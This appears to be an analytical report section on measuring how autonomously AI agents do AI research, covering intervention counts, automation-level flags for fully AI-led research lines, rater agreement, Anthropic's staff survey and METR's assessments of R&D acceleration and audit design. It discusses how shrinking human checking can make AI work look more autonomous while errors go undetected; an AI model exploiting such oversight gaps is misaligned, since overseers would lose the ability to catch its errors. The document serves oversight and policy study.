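An agent may need fewer interventions because it makes fewer mistakes, or because people have stopped looking for them. Suppose 30 of every 100 tasks contain a serious error, and people fix every error they find. If they check 80% of tasks at random, they find and correct 24 errors. If they later check only 30%, they correct nine:

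| | People check 80% | People check 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an intervention | 24 | 9 |
| Tasks that appear to succeed without help | 76 | 91 |
| Tasks with an undetected error | 6 | 21 |
| Tasks with a correct final result | 94 | 79 |

The apparent rate of success without intervention rises by 15 points, while the quality of the work falls by the same amount. A classifier could catch some of the errors by looking for independent evidence, such as a failed test, but not if it treated the researcher's acceptance as proof of success.

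This possibility is worth taking seriously because the time available to supervise each agent has fallen at OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues also note that Anthropic, in a report on one of its models, warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. But people who trust a reliable agent are right to check it less, so less checking is not always a sign of carelessness.

Companies could have experts recheck a random sample of sessions in which nobody intervened. If the error rate among these sessions stayed constant while interventions fell, the agents had probably improved. If it rose, some of the apparent autonomy came from people neglecting to check the agents' work.

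### Lines of research in which AI leads every task

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report the automation level for each category of task in a standard list, and flag any line of research in which every task is AI-led (AL4 or above). Anthropic has published automation levels only as shares of its total work, while OpenAI has published success rates by task category but no automation levels.

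Their concern is that a company-wide figure can hide a closed loop, in which AI systems lead every step of improving other AI systems. Consider two companies that each have six lines of research. Each line includes one task from every phase of Epoch AI's pipeline, making 36 tasks in all. AI leads six tasks at each company:

| Line of research | Phases AI leads at company A | Phases AI leads at company B |
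|---|---|---|
| Training data | All six | Decide |
| Training speed | None | Design |
| Model architecture | None | Build |
| Evaluation | None | Run |
| Interpretability | None | Analyze |
| Safety monitoring | None | Communicate |

AI leads about 17% of the tasks at both companies. If the six AI-led tasks are all at AL4 and the other 30 at AL2, both companies also average 2.3. At company A, though, AI leads all the research on training data, from choosing the question to reporting the result. At company B, people lead five of the six phases in every line of research.

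Reporting by task category would not show this either, because AI leads one in six tasks in every phase at both companies. Only the flag would distinguish the two companies, which is a strong reason to include it.

People may still correct every task in a flagged line, so an outsider would also need to know the number and content of the interventions to judge how closed the loop was. The flag would also depend on where a company draws the boundaries of a line. Company A could avoid it by grouping training data with training speed, where people lead every task. Requiring companies to report lines in which AI leads all but one or two tasks would catch some smaller changes of this kind, but not one this large.

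Pistillo and colleagues say that the California Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring reporting similar to Anthropic's. The recommendation comes from *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the agency's report to the governor, dated November 16, 2026. According to its subtitle, the report recommends "legislative enhancements" to the state's AI safety laws, so companies would have no new duty until California changed the law. If the new law required only company-wide shares like the ones Anthropic publishes, companies A and B could submit identical figures.

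## Judgements by researchers and outside assessors

Some human contributions never appear in a log, such as a decision a team makes over lunch. An outside assessor can learn about them by asking the people who were there.

### Ratings by the ZGCM-1 team

Nine core contributors to ZGCM-1, a small open language model for mathematics and web search, rated how autonomous the team's AI agents had been during the model's development. Each contributor rated 11 categories of task on a five-level scale. Experimentation and deployment reached level 4. Architecture and algorithm design was at level 2 and never exceeded level 3, and *ZGCM-1* describes this work as more dependent on human judgment and direction.

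A count of interventions could have given the opposite impression. If the contributors had chosen the architecture themselves and asked an agent only to code it, the agent might have needed no corrections. The log would then show no interventions in architecture because people had made the important decisions themselves. A contributor who rates the whole category can take those decisions into account.

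Ratings can also reflect the preparation done before launch, which a count of interventions after launch leaves out. The team's agents shared a harness that contained tested scripts, workflows and debugging experience, and a contributor who had helped build it would have some idea of how much it helped.

The 99 ratings are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only nine people. A contributor who thinks highly of agents may give high ratings in all 11 categories, and few people know every part of a large project equally well. The contributors were also rating their own project, and the paper presents the agents' role as one of its achievements, so they had a reason to rate the agents highly. The low ratings for architecture are more believable because they go against that incentive, although researchers may also like to think their most creative work is hard to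 automate. Outsiders could check the ratings by scoring the same tasks from the project's records, without seeing the contributors' ratings.

### How often raters agree

Some of the best evidence on the reliability of such ratings comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, for which Claude rates how far AI has automated each type of task. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, reports that when Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff, they matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task chose the same level only 35% of the time.

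Some of this agreement is luck. A standard correction is:

agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 0 for raters who agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 for raters who always agree. If the raters had used all six levels equally often, chance agreement would be 17%, and agreement among the staff would score about 0.2. If they had mostly used three levels, chance agreement would be about 33%, and the staff would score close to zero. Agreement between Claude and the staff would score about 0.5 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

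Claude's higher agreement doesn't prove that its ratings are more accurate. Suppose the right level for a task is 3, and each staff member picks 3 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 4 a quarter of the time. Two staff members would agree 37.5% of the time, while a model that always picked 3 would agree with a staff member 50% of the time. But if the right level were 4 and the staff made the same picks because they tended to underrate the task, the model would still agree with them 50% of the time, even though its rating would always be wrong.

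The 97% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a one-level disagreement, between AL3 and AL4, can change whether Claude counts as "leading" a task.

Averaging the ratings of more raters reduces random errors, but not errors that all the raters share. The average of nine independent ratings, as in the ZGCM-1 exercise, varies only a third as much as a single rating.

### Anthropic's survey about replacing researchers

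In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of its autonomy tests were no longer informative because its models had become too good at them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examines that survey.

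The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a "drop-in" replacement for an L4 within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. L4 here is Anthropic's job grade for entry-level researchers, not the autonomy level of the same name. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose that answer, and five chose something else. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

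METR graded its other objections by severity. A significant issue adds meaningful uncertainty but doesn't change the report's main conclusion, and a minor one is very unlikely to change it.

| Objection | Severity |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers every probability from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| AI could dramatically speed up progress before it fully automates research | Significant |
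| Anthropic didn't argue for treating AI research as an early sign of automation in other sciences | Significant |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged low answers | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |

The first objection is especially damaging because the 16 people would have given the same answer whether they all thought there was a 45% chance or a 1% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague within three months. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

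The doubts about staff judgment come from METR's earlier trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity. METR was particularly skeptical that people who had spent little time using a model could estimate what it might achieve with better tools. The survey's wording could have lowered the estimates. Its introduction described it as a main input for ruling a higher safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". But METR's research also suggests that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, which could have raised the estimates.

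Following up with only one group can bias the result even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose six people misread the question, and three answer too high while three answer too low. Following up with only the first three lowers the result and leaves the other three errors uncorrected. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure.

Sample size matters less than these problems. If the 15 people who ended up below 50% were a random sample, as many as 18% of all staff could have disagreed with them, at the 95% confidence level. Surveying 150 people would narrow that range but wouldn't fix the flaws in the question.

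Anthropic told METR that the person who hadn't answered directly "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report and prepared an updated review that accounted for those corrections. Anthropic had written that it expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous in future.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research, and there had been no credible reports of it doing so after months of public use. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though the review appeared without redactions.

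### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR's later and much deeper investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

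METR held about 15 interviews and received a great deal of internal data from Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes METR's summary of what it could see. The data covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power, the efficiency of training methods, code output, staff surveys and spending on agents. METR also saw internal documents on autonomous research contributions. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

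METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Globaia reports that the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since then. METR puts the ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

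That interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the data, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The 1.4 figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, but it may be too low if the rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the added speed, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast.

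Even so, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people. By Globaia's summary, AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers describe "signs of life". If METR is right on both points, a company can double its rate of progress while people still take part in all its most important advances.

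### What "fully autonomous" meant

METR's public summary doesn't specify how much human help a "fully autonomous" contribution could include. The finding appears to rest on interviews and Anthropic's internal documents. If so, the company's researchers probably did much of the classifying, and they may not all have used the phrase the same way. For example, they might disagree about whether a training improvement counts as autonomous if the agent found it after a single hint.

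A contribution could also fail to meet the description for reasons unrelated to autonomy. A small improvement would not qualify even if an agent made it entirely alone, because it was not highly significant. A large improvement to evaluation software might not qualify either, if the software was not among the most important parts of training. Agents might make 200 improvements in a quarter, 150 of them without any steering, while people steered all ten of the largest. The agents would then have made most of the improvements alone, but no highly significant ones.

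An assessor could avoid this ambiguity by listing the largest advances of the period and recording how people helped with each. The list would also show whether people contributed the central idea or only approved the computing budget.

### Where insiders and outsiders differ

Individual researchers report much larger gains than METR found for the company. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview quadrupled their output, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported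 with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

The October figure comes from informal polls on Slack and interviews. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. Suppose AI makes a share f of the company's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged:

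overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/12)

With f at 55%, the overall speed-up is about two. The employees and METR could therefore both be right, since the employees had particular tasks in mind and METR was judging the company as a whole.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. This may be easier to answer than a question about multiples, but it measures how useful the agents are rather than how independently they work. A researcher might give up as much to keep an agent that needs constant correction as to keep one that works alone.

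Anthropic was more cautious than METR in its official statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

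METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outside assessors can also be wrong. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and changed its view after seeing the internal data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that team members still disagreed to some extent about the result. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

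Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that METR had "complete independence" and that many of its conclusions matched his own. Their agreement would be stronger confirmation if METR had not worked largely from data that Anthropic had collected. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so increase the risks. He said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full reply.

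### The access needed to verify a count

METR didn't set out to count interventions. Its public list of data doesn't include logs of researchers' sessions with agents, although Anthropic redacted the detailed version of that list. Interviews and company-wide data can support a broad judgment that AI mainly assists, but they can't establish how many times people steered a particular project.

To verify a count, an assessor would need to choose the projects from a complete list of launches, including abandoned ones. If the company chose, it could pick the projects with the fewest recorded interventions. For each project, the assessor would need the initial brief, the instructions built into the harness and every message to the agent. Help can also reach an agent indirectly, so the assessor would have to check team chats, code changes, approvals and server repairs from the same period.

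Interviews would still be useful for finding what the records missed. Before showing each researcher the log, the assessor could ask them to describe how they had helped. If a researcher remembered changing the research question in a meeting and the log contained only a new prompt, the assessor would know to look for similar gaps elsewhere.

The number of projects an assessor needs to check depends on how common unreported steering is. Suppose 10% of the projects that a company reports as free of steering did involve some, and the assessor always finds it when checking a project. The chance of finding at least one such project in a random sample of n is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 79% for 15 projects and 95% for 29. At four working days per project, checking 29 would take 116 days. METR's team spent the equivalent of about 137 days at Anthropic, so an audit of this size seems feasible.

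Confidentiality should be less of an obstacle here than it was for METR's assessment. An assessor could publish the number and type of interventions in each project without revealing the training methods that McCandlish wants to protect. The text of the messages would probably have to stay private, so the public couldn't check whether a "repair" was really a hint about method. Two assessors could classify the messages separately and publish how often they agreed. If they agreed no more often than the two Anthropic employees who rated the same tasks, readers would know to treat the count as a rough estimate.
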